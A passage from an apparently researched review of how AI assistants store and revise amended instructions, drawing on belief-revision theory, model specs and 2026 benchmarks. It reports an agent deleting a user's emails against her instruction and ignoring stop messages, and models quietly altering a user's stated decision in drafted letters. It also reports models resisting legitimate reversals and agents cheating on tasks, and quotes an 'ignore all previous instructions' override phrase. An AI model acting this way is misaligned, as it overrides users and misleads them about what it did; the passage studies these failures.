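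The six fields may still not be enough. They don't include the user's reasons, for instance, which the budget example showed can matter too.

### Simpler policies need fewer fields

The assistant can drop a field if its policy never uses the difference that the field records.

If the latest instruction always wins, the record doesn't need to include priority. Both histories in the priority row then lead to the table, so the assistant overrules the manager in the first. The record still needs the order of the messages, but not their exact dates, unless users refer to those dates or the assistant has to reconstruct past versions. If every message is a complete new brief, the assistant stores only the newest one and doesn't need the order either. That message may still have a limited scope or an end date.

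An assistant that asks the user about every conflict doesn't need to record the priority or order of instructions to resolve them. It still needs the instructions' contents to notice conflicts, and it will interrupt the user more often. An assistant that starts afresh for each task doesn't need a scope field to separate tasks. It doesn't need an expiry field either if no instruction ends during a task.

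The record doesn't need the last field if new prohibitions always override old permissions and users can't take back a cancellation. The assistant can then delete a cancelled instruction and store a countermand as an ordinary instruction with the opposite content. If users could take back a cancellation, one might write "you needn't send it on Friday" and then "ignore my last message". The assistant would have to restore the request for Friday, which it couldn't do after deleting the request. If nobody will ever review or undo the assistant's past actions, it doesn't need to distinguish abrogation from annulment or keep dated versions.

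## How do present AI assistants store and rank past instructions?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its central part is the chain of command, a procedure for resolving conflicts between instructions.

### Which instruction prevails

In the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, every instruction has a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root (rules in the Spec that neither developers nor users can override), system (further rules and messages from OpenAI), developer (whoever builds an application on the model), user, and guideline (defaults that give way easily). Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. To work out which instructions apply, the model should:

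1. Collect every instruction in the Spec and the conversation that might be relevant.
2. Set aside any that conflicts with the wording or intent of an applicable higher-level instruction.
3. Set aside any that a later message at the same level contradicts, overrides or makes irrelevant.
4. Set aside any that looks like a mistake, and follow the rest.

OpenAI has since reorganized the Model Spec around five values, as it announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions an updated chain of command, but Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

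The procedure gives the right answers for users A and B. A's third message, "not both", contradicts the second, which asked for both, so the procedure discards the second. The third message doesn't contradict A's first, so the assistant keeps Friday and leaves out the table. For B, the same steps keep the table and drop Friday.

This assumes that the second message didn't already make the first irrelevant, as it would if the user meant it as a new brief. OpenAI's 2025 text has a default for a similar doubt. If the model can't tell whether a user is following up or changing the subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, using the time between messages as one clue. On that approach, A's second message adds to the first, which supports C2 over Lehmann's I5.

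The third step works less well when several instructions conflict only in combination. If a user asks for Friday in one message and the table in the next, the instruction "not both" contradicts neither request alone, so all three instructions stay in force and the model can't follow them all. OpenAI wants the model to look for such conflicts and resolve them by considering the higher authority and the overall purpose. If the user's intent is still unclear, the model should state its assumptions or ask.

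It is also unclear whether an instruction comes back once the user withdraws the one that replaced it. Suppose the user says "on Friday", then "neither Friday nor the table", then "at least one of the two". Each later message contradicts the one before it. Step 2 covers only higher-level instructions that still apply, but the 2025 wording of step 3 has no such condition. Read literally, step 3 leaves "on Friday" cancelled by a message that no longer applies, whereas lexicographic revision restores Friday. The model should also consider the user's underlying intent, which may lead it to restore Friday anyway.

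When messages come from different levels, the later one can have no effect. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor and give hints instead of solutions. A student then tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, so the success postulate doesn't hold for the student's message.

An earlier instruction can also determine how to interpret a later one from the same person. Suppose a user writes "treat what I send today as suggestions until I write 'final'", and then "leave out the table". The later message conflicts with the request for the table, but the user has already said to treat it as a suggestion for now. The theory of revision applies only after the assistant has settled what a message means, and here the assistant needs the older message to settle that.

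Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the corresponding document for the Claude models. It distinguishes three "principals" whose instructions Claude should consider: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines, such as on medical advice or cybersecurity. Anthropic wants Claude to put these ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. As in Alchourrón and Makinson's hierarchies, the constitution's priority over a guideline doesn't depend on which came first. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. This difference matters for storage because a designer can work out which fields a rule uses, but will find it much harder to predict what information the assistant will need for good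 judgment.

### What OpenAI's rules require the assistant to know

The 2025 Spec defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, content and a few technical fields. The role identifies the message's source (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), which determines its authority. Of the six fields of an instruction record, this format covers content and priority, and the list preserves the order. The format has no field for the time of a message, although the time between messages is supposed to help the model judge whether an old instruction is still relevant. For the model to know the date, an application has to put it in the text. The same is true of an instruction's scope and expiry, and of whether a message cancels an earlier instruction or commands the opposite.

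The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new subsection on memories and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, if a user asks for the board's copy in French, the assistant shouldn't record that the user wants reports in French.

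The model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. A preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. To follow this rule in later conversations, the assistant must know which of its notes are inferences. If a note contains only "prefers short reports", the assistant can't tell whether the user asked for short reports or happened to accept two in a row. KIberblick adds that the model must not claim to have saved or deleted something when it doesn't know whether it has.

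These rules are targets, and OpenAI measured 87% overall compliance with the Spec for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its earlier models. The rules also apply only to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that custom instructions and memory are features of the product around the model. The product determines which instructions reach the model, and the chain of command can rank only those.

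### The conversation and its summary

In the simplest arrangement, the application sends the model the whole conversation each time the user writes. As long as the conversation fits in the model's context window (the text it can process at once), the model has the complete history in order and determines again for each reply which instructions are in force.

Context windows are limited, though. OpenAI explains in its 2025 Spec that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, it truncates the conversation and gives priority to the newest and most relevant information. The user may not know what is still in the model's context. For A and B, the first message is most at risk because it is the oldest and looks superfluous, since the second message repeats it and adds something. But the assistant still needs the first message under lexicographic revision.

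Compaction is an alternative to cutting. When the conversation approaches the limit, the application asks a model to summarize the older messages, and then replaces them with the summary. What survives depends on how the model writes it. Three summaries of A's first two messages might be:

- "The report goes out on Friday with the full table."
- "The user asked for Friday, and later for Friday with the full table."
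- "The report goes out on Friday with the full table. If both can't be done, keep Friday."

The first summary contains only the current rules, and it is equally accurate for B. The second is a short history. The third describes part of an ordering of the possibilities, which is enough for the message "not both". Its last sentence is the assistant's inference, so the summary should mark it as one. That inference may also become outdated, like the conditionals in Gärdenfors's triviality result, and the assistant has to reconsider it if A later stresses that the table is essential.

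A person who wants to know what an assistant is working on would probably prefer the first summary, because it is the shortest and includes every rule currently in force. So a summary can be faithful to the rule set and still lose information that the next amendment requires. Testing a summary means comparing how the assistant would respond to possible later messages with the summary and with the full conversation. This matters more when compaction is repeated, because each summary starts from the previous one, and whatever an earlier summary left out can't be recovered unless the application keeps the original messages somewhere else.

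A summary can also change the authority of its contents. Under the 2025 Spec, the model's own messages and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to them. If a summary arrives as an assistant message, or a memory tool returns an old request, the user's instruction formally loses the authority it had. The application therefore has to tell the model to treat such text as coming from the user, but that would also give the user's authority to any text the summary took from a web page. Storing the source with each item avoids both errors.

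### Instruction files

Coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, often read a file of standing instructions, commonly named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. People can write and edit this file, so it is almost literally a belief base. It keeps the instruction "send the report the day before the board meets" separate from the date that follows from it. But when someone changes a line, the old one is gone from the file. Version control, which programmers use to keep dated copies of their files, may still have the old line, but the agent has to look there to find it.

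*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Wu, 2026) studied what happens when such a file no longer matches the project. Wu built 40 Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and the existing code followed another, for example printing messages instead of logging them. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also changed the old code to fit the file, and 17 of those runs ended with failing tests.

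Wu attributes this to how the two sources reach the model. The file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower. On this explanation, the agents ranked sources much as the chain of command does, with no way to account for evidence that an instruction is out of date. Claude Code's remarks show that it did notice the conflict.

Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, giving the existing code precedence. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, the rewriting stopped, and all the tests passed. This priority rule was enough without any history because the file was the outdated source in every project.

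A team that has just decided to switch from printing to logging would have the opposite problem. It would update the file first, while the old code still printed. The file and code would look the same as in a project with a stale file, but here the agent should follow the file. No fixed ranking of the two sources handles both projects correctly. The dates of the latest changes would usually distinguish the two projects, and so would a reason in the file, such as "we are moving to logging".

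### Notes and dated versions

To remember things from one conversation to the next, an assistant can extract notes. A typical design works as follows:

1. After a message, a language model picks out anything worth keeping and writes it as a short note.
2. The program searches the store for similar notes.
3. The model compares the new note with those it found, and decides whether to add it, overwrite an old note, delete one, or do nothing.
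4. In a later conversation, the program retrieves the notes that seem relevant and puts them into the context window.

Each of these steps can lose information. In the third step, the "do nothing" option usually applies when the store already contains the note, so it works like Lehmann's I4 and discards repetitions. Overwriting and deleting discard the past altogether, leaving only a base for the current rules in the store.

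A store with dated versions avoids the deletions. When a new note contradicts an old one, the program keeps the old one and gives it an end date. If each note has separate dates for when the store received it and when it takes effect, the store can also represent a retroactive change, as in Governatori and Rotolo's dated versions of a legal system. An append-only log is simpler, because the program adds every message at the end and never changes an entry.

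The following table classifies these designs by what survives.

| Mechanism | What survives | Can it separate A from B after two messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | The history | Yes |
| Truncated conversation | The recent part of the history | Not once the first message is gone |
| Summary | Current rules, part of an ordering, or a short history | Only if the summary mentions the first request or its priority |
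| Instruction file | A belief base for the current rules | Only if someone writes the priority down |
| Notes that the program overwrites | A belief base for the current rules | No |
| Notes with dated versions | The history of the notes | Yes, if the assistant also reads the closed notes |
| Append-only log | The history | Yes |

Present AI assistants don't store an ordering of all possible worlds. A summary or file may contain a sentence about priorities, and the chain of command ranks sources of instructions, but the model must construct the rest of the ordering from the text when a conflict arises.

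A history also doesn't help if the assistant doesn't read it. Suppose a store with dated versions closes A's note "on Friday" when the note "on Friday, with the table" replaces it. If the program retrieves only open notes, the model receives the same input for A as for B. A log can fail in the same way when it is too long to read in full and the search returns only the newest entries.

### Users A and B in two stores

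Suppose one assistant keeps a single note on the report and overwrites it after each message, while another keeps a log.

| After message | Overwriting store, A | Overwriting store, B | Log, A | Log, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Friday | Table | Friday | Table |
| Second | Friday and table | Friday and table | Friday; both | Table; both |
| Third | Same note and same message as B | Same note and same message as A | Friday; both; not both | Table; both; not both |

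The overwriting store loses the difference between A and B at the second message, before there is any conflict. The note still correctly describes what each user wants at that point. When "not both" arrives, the model has the same note and the same message for A and B. It may still answer them differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, but that difference doesn't reflect what the users asked for. With the log, the assistant can work backwards from the newest entry, keeping "not both", skipping "both", and keeping the first request, which is Friday for A and the table for B.

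Many memory stores divide messages into small notes, such as one for the day and one for the table. Dates can then help, depending on which dates are used. Suppose a third user, C, asks for Friday and then, separately, for the table. Under lexicographic revision, "not both" should leave C with the table, because that is the latest request that "not both" allows.

| User | Friday: first asked, last asked | Table: first asked, last asked | After "not both" |
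|---|---|---|---|
| A | Message 1, message 2 | Message 2, message 2 | Friday without the table |
| B | Message 2, message 2 | Message 1, message 2 | The table, and not on Friday |
| C | Message 1, message 1 | Message 2, message 2 | The table, and not on Friday |

A note's creation date alone doesn't distinguish user A from user C, and the date of its latest update alone doesn't distinguish A from B. Storing both dates distinguishes all three users, but the assistant also needs a policy that uses the dates properly. Following the newer note is right for C but wrong for A, whose second message asked for the two things as a package and whose third withdrew the package.

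### What the revision postulates can guarantee for a memory store

A designer could build such a store and prove that it satisfies the AGM postulates. For an overwriting store, the proof would not solve the problem of A and B. If the new contents depend only on the current rules and the latest message, the impossibility result applies, and the store can't also satisfy C2.

The usual way of updating notes may not satisfy the basic postulates. Suppose the store contains "on Friday" and "include the table", and the new note is "not both". If the model compares the new note with one old note at a time, it will find no conflict and add it, making the store inconsistent. Vacuity fails if the model overwrites "French for the board" with "English for the staff", since the two are compatible and should both stay. Extensionality fails if the search finds an old note when the user writes "don't send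 it on Friday" but misses it when the user writes "hold it until the weekend".

A log that the assistant evaluates by lexicographic revision does better in theory. It satisfies the AGM postulates for states and C1 to C4, provided that every input is consistent and the program has the right formula for every message. A solver can then calculate which instructions are in force. However, the language model normally has to translate the user's English into formulas first. It has to determine whether "on Friday, with the full table" is one request or two, whether it replaces the earlier one, and whether "hold it until the weekend" conflicts with Friday. Only tests with real messages can establish how often the model produces the right formulas, although a proof can cover what the program does with them.

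## How well do AI assistants handle instructions that are later amended?

An assistant can mishandle an amendment for three reasons. It may have lost the earlier instruction, it may have the instruction but not act on it, or it may act on it with the wrong priority. User A, who should get the report on Friday without the table, could run into any of these:

| Cause | What happens with user A | How an experimenter could recognize it |
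|---|---|---|
| The assistant lost the record | The model receives only "Friday, with the full table" | The first request is missing from the model's input |
| It has the record but doesn't use it | The model receives "on Friday" as a separate, earlier request and answers as if it weren't there | The model can repeat the request but doesn't act on it |
| It uses the record with the wrong priority | The model considers both requests and keeps the table | The reply follows a real request, but one that should have given way |

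User A gets the wrong report in all three cases, so a benchmark that scores only the final reply can't distinguish them. Some experiments from 2026 can distinguish them because they also check what the model received or what it could repeat.

### When compaction loses the instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a summary replaces the older messages in the agent's conversation. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The agent then began deleting emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw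 AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds, while Gizmodo reported that her whole inbox was gone.

Yue sent the agent several messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she reached the computer and stopped it herself. Compaction may explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued, because the stop messages were new. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the compaction explanation to Yue, and nobody seems to have confirmed it independently.

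In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident as an experiment. They gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the same kind of instruction, and compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens (units of text of about a word or less). A scripted user then told the agent to continue, without authorizing any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted at least one afterwards in 30 of them.

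The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75, so losing the instruction accounts for most of the deletions. But the agent sometimes disobeyed the instruction even with it in its context. When the user repeated it in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 such instructions in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of them. They measured how often a model complied when it received:

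1. the full conversation, including the instruction;
2. the full conversation without the instruction;
3. the summary of the conversation;
4. a summary with the instruction added at the end.

This design can separate the first cause from the other two. If the model complies in the fourth condition but not in the third, compaction lost the instruction. If it fails in both, the model had the instruction but didn't follow it. The second condition shows how often the model would have behaved correctly by chance. When a separate program extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary, over 90% survived, and the model complied in 93% to 96% of cases. So most of these failures came from lost instructions, and a fairly simple change prevented them.

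Stronger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the prompt for the summary included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

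On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left 0.51 of the three rules out of each summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Some of the difference may come from how often each model compacted, because rules left out of one summary are also missing from later ones. Lost rules don't explain the cheating that Salle and colleagues saw, because it began before the first compaction, when the agents still had all three rules.

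Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover what it was building from its own files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation.

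Instructions can also lose influence while they are still in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this effect from deletion by compaction, and other researchers attribute it to models paying less attention to each instruction as the context grows.

### When the model has the instruction but doesn't follow it

Models' accuracy fell with each turn on Multi-IF, a 2024 benchmark that gives them instructions over three turns. Multi-IF only adds instructions, while newer tests use longer conversations and more kinds of change.

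In *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), simulated users talk to an assistant for 50 turns. They give instructions about form and style, taken from real conversations, and in some versions add or replace instructions along the way. Another language model judges whether each reply follows every instruction in force. Averaged over 11 models, accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns even with a single instruction that never changed. It fell by 38% with three instructions given at the start, and by 63% with three given one at a time.

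The last figure partly reflects the growing number of instructions, because those conversations started with one and ended with three. But as soon as the third instruction arrived, accuracy dropped below that of the conversations with all three from the start. Replacing an instruction did much less harm. Accuracy returned to its original level after each replacement, although it then declined faster than before. The judge checked only the instructions in force, so the results don't show whether the models sometimes also kept following old ones.

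We can't tell from these results what caused the failures. The program dropped the oldest messages when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, so some instructions may have been missing. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. Its conversations have only 4 to 10 user turns, the model receives the whole conversation, and a program checks the final reply. It includes only tasks that a strong model had solved in at least one of eight attempts. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still satisfied every instruction in 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%.

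Length made no detectable difference within this range, and the models broke early instructions no more often than recent ones. The number of instructions mattered much more. With three instructions, most models passed about a third as often as with one. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in satisfying several instructions at once, not in remembering them. Their conclusion is convincing for short conversations, but it doesn't rule out the decline that Canaverde and colleagues found over 50 turns.

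Kruthof (2026), in *Models Recall What They Violate*, had seven models develop research ideas under fixed constraints while a user pressed for changes. At intervals, the models had to restate the constraints. In more than half of their conversations, four of the seven broke a constraint they had restated correctly, according to one judge. Another judge put the number of models at six. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but forgetting can't explain these failures.

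Withdrawn instructions cause the opposite error, because the model may go on following them. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, tested this with scripted users who add, change and withdraw formatting instructions over four to eight turns. The small model Llama 3.1 8B followed 79% of the instructions in force, and obeyed 11% of the withdrawn ones that it would rarely have satisfied by accident. Varshney and Yadav then trained it to write down the current state of the instructions before each reply, including a list of those withdrawn. They also tried giving the untrained model a correct list from outside:

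| Version of the model | State written correctly | Withdrawn instructions still followed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 11.0% |
| Trained to track the state | 92% | 25.8% |
| Also trained against following withdrawn instructions | 89% | 4.2% |
| Untrained, with a list of the instructions in force | – | 8.4% |
| Untrained, with withdrawn instructions listed as "do not follow" | – | 33.3% |

The second row clearly shows the second cause. The model nearly always recorded that the user had withdrawn an instruction, but its training to obey instructions had made it follow withdrawn ones more than twice as often as before. The third version recorded withdrawals at almost the same rate but made far fewer errors, because its extra training contrasted replies that followed withdrawn instructions with replies that didn't. This training also made the model worse at following instructions on a general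 benchmark.

*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) found the same error in programming. A user asks for several extra functions in every solution and later withdraws one of the requests. The model sometimes keeps writing that function, occasionally next to a comment saying the function has been removed. An 8-billion-parameter model made this error in 1.1% of cases when the user had made two such requests, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models never made it in about 600 cases each.

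A one-sentence reminder that the user had withdrawn the request reduced the error from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant sentence of similar length had no detectable effect. This seems to conflict with the last row of the table, where naming the withdrawn instructions made performance worse. A reminder about one request may work differently from a list of forbidden ones, but neither study tests this.

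Both studies got good results by giving the model only the instructions in force. In Zhu's experiment the error then disappeared, although more of the programs came out in an unreadable format. A list of the instructions in force would be identical for users A and B after two messages, so the program must keep a fuller record from which to produce the next list. Zhu's program keeps withdrawn instructions on file but doesn't give them to the model.

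### When an old record outranks a new one

Long-term memory adds a difficulty because the assistant must decide which of its notes still apply. Older benchmarks hardly tested this. According to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), LongMemEval (2024) updates a fact in at most two sessions before asking about it, and PersonaMem (2025) in at most three.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which new information makes an old memory outdated without contradicting it outright. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The assistant then gets three kinds of prompt: a question about whether the user still cycles to work, a request that assumes so (for a bicycle maintenance plan), and a request that mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg (for a commuting plan). Both pieces of information are always in the conversation, which can run to 150,000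 tokens.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% correct overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. When the new and old information concerned the same matter, such as two statements about where the user lives, Gemini recognized the change in 92% of cases if asked directly, but rejected a request that relied on the outdated fact in only 30%. When the new information concerned a different matter, as with the leg and the bicycle, these figures fell to 69% and 14%. These cases resemble the budget example, where the assistant must notice that a rule has lost its basis.

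Chao and colleagues also looked inside LightMem, a program that stores notes for a language model and retrieves them later. Its results show all three causes at once. When the question was whether the old fact still held:

- LightMem failed to retrieve the new information in 22.5% of cases, so the model never saw it.
- It ranked an old note first in 88.2% of cases, and a new one first in only 5.2%.
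- When it did retrieve the new information, the model still answered wrongly in 56.1% of cases.

LightMem's errors began when it stored the notes. When it received new information, it found the corresponding old note 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of these notes as needing an update. Chao and colleagues built an alternative that identifies which old notes are out of date as it stores each new session. With the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, their program scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% without any memory program. It was much better at rejecting outdated assumptions than at planning around the new facts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at this planning without it.

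Marking a note as withdrawn isn't enough if the retrieval program ignores the mark. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five major memory systems for agents and found that none reliably withheld revoked policies. Although the record was complete, agents retrieved these policies and acted on them as if they were still current, even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. In one system, a single retrieval setting determined whether the agent behaved safely.

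An old record can also override a new instruction that the model has clearly understood. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested six models, each of which spent ten rounds discussing with a simulated executive whether it had been right to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that went against the position they had reached, such as an email offering Alex the job back. In 45 runs per model, GPT-5.5 wrote the message every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44 times, but Kimi K2.6 wrote it only 26 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 4 times. In most of its other replies, Claude asked the user to explain or reconsider first.

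Yang's controls make it fairly clear that priority was the cause. Without the earlier discussion, all five models tested this way wrote the message every time. With it, the models, including GPT-5.5, which had never resisted, could nearly always state a position based on the discussion when the user asked for their opinion. All six therefore had access to the discussion but differed in how much authority they gave it.

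In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation not to take a company public and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies did what the founder asked. In 36, the model wrote an email to the board but changed the decision, for example to a pause. Users can miss such changes. In a further experiment with scripted replies, 60 people asked an assistant to cancel an investment and received a letter that only suspended it. Of these, 45 sent the letter.

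Resistance isn't always a mistake, because a good adviser may question a sudden reversal. Yang also describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. This user had given the old instruction precedence, whereas in the case of Alex the models gave precedence to their own interpretation of the past.

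### Tests of belief revision

No published experiment seems to test language models directly against the AGM postulates or those of Darwiche and Pearl, but two come close. *DeltaLogic* (2026) gives a model some premises and a question, then changes one premise and asks again. On 30 such problems, the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered 67% correctly before the change and 47% after. Models were better at accepting a new premise that supported a conclusion than at giving up a conclusion that had lost its support. In one test set, when the change removed a supporting premise, Qwen3-4B never revised its answer correctly, while Phi-4-mini did so in two thirds of cases.

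A model can also look consistent without revising well. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, got 40% right after the change, but only because it gave a noncommittal answer every time.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests newer models with pairs of findings that differ only in the direction of the result. If a model is consistent, the change in its estimate after seeing both findings together should equal the sum of the changes after seeing each one alone. The odds calculated in these two ways differed by a factor of almost 6 for one Qwen3 model, but by only about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14% for Claude Opus 5. This requirement comes from probability theory and doesn't correspond to any of the postulates, but the results suggest that leading models have become much more consistent in how they combine evidence.

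Some of the postulates would be easy to test. For extensionality, an experimenter could word the same amendment in two ways and compare the results. For C2, the experimenter could insert a message that the next one contradicts and check whether the result changes. Violating C2 might sometimes be reasonable, though, because C2 gives doubtful results when a user takes back only part of a message.

### Do any experiments vary only the history?

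According to the theory, two users who have the same rules in force and send the same amendment should sometimes get different responses. No published study seems to test such a case. Several studies hold the current situation fixed and vary what came before, but in all of them the right response stays the same.

Yang's study comes closest. In one version of the discussion about Alex, the executive consistently defended the decision. In another, the executive had doubts but kept returning to the same view. Both versions ended with the same position and the same request. Kimi K2.6 wrote the email in 8 of 15 runs after the first version and in 4 of 15 after the second. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the history had no effect. The position shared by both versions was also an opinion about a past decision, not a set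 of instructions.

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) gave models the same information in different orders. They did worse when the ambiguous part of a task came before its clarification than when the clarification came first. Laban and colleagues (2025) had earlier split complete instructions into pieces that a user reveals one at a time, and models did worse with the pieces than with the complete instructions. Human annotators checked that the pieces had the same meaning as the original, according to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) used the same kind of conversation but replaced the assistant's earlier replies with neutral text. The final results changed even when the length stayed the same.

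In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models revised a text to meet an exact length and sometimes got stuck repeating earlier drafts. Deleting the history at that point made GLM move on from the repeated draft 49 percentage points more often, but raised its final success rate by only 5 points.

These experiments show that history affects what models do. But the user wanted the same thing under every history, so any difference in the model's behavior was an error. With users A and B, the error would be to respond to both in the same way. A model that ignored the past entirely would do well in most of these tests but would fail with either A or B every time.

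The compaction tests don't cover this case either. A summary passes if it contains the instructions in force, so a summary that is identical for A and B would pass.

The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult. It would use many pairs like A and B, and give the model either the full conversation, a summary, or a summary with the first message restored. If the model failed only when given just the summary, the cause would be a lost record. If it also failed with the full conversation, the experimenter could ask it which requests the user had made and which should take precedence. If it answered both questions correctly but still produced the wrong report, it would have failed to use its record. If it got only the second question wrong, that would suggest it had misjudged which request takes priority.

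### Do longer contexts and better retrieval solve the problem?

One can argue that the difficulty is temporary. If a model can process an entire conversation, no program has to summarize it, and if good search can find any old message, nothing is really lost. Salle and colleagues' figures support the first part of this argument. Each compaction is a chance to lose a rule, and models compacted less often when the token limit was higher. When they forced compaction at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. At 380,000 tokens, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between 0.7 and 2.

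Better models also make some errors less often. The stronger models in Zhu's experiment never followed withdrawn requests. The best model in Canaverde and colleagues' study lost at most 12% of its accuracy over 50 turns with a single instruction, less than half the average loss. The newest models in any of these experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, already have stronger successors. The best assistants now in use may therefore have lower error rates than those above.

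A longer context helps only if the model fails because it has lost the record of earlier instructions. In Xu and colleagues' short conversations, the models had every instruction and still failed most tasks. In Chao and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro had both the old and the new information in its context and went wrong almost half the time. Salle and colleagues tried saving the complete history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. Task scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark. They measured only task performance, so the file may still have helped the agents follow the rules.

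Better retrieval has a similar limit. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated note can be just as relevant to a question as a current one, so a search for relevant notes will find both. It proposes keeping old notes rather than deleting them, since they can still be useful, and recording which notes depend on which others, much as a truth maintenance system records reasons.

More memory can introduce errors. The models in Yang's study complied every time when they had no history, and began to resist only once they had a long discussion to refer to. An assistant that remembers years of conversations will be less likely to lose user A's first request, but it will have many more old requests that could wrongly override a new one.
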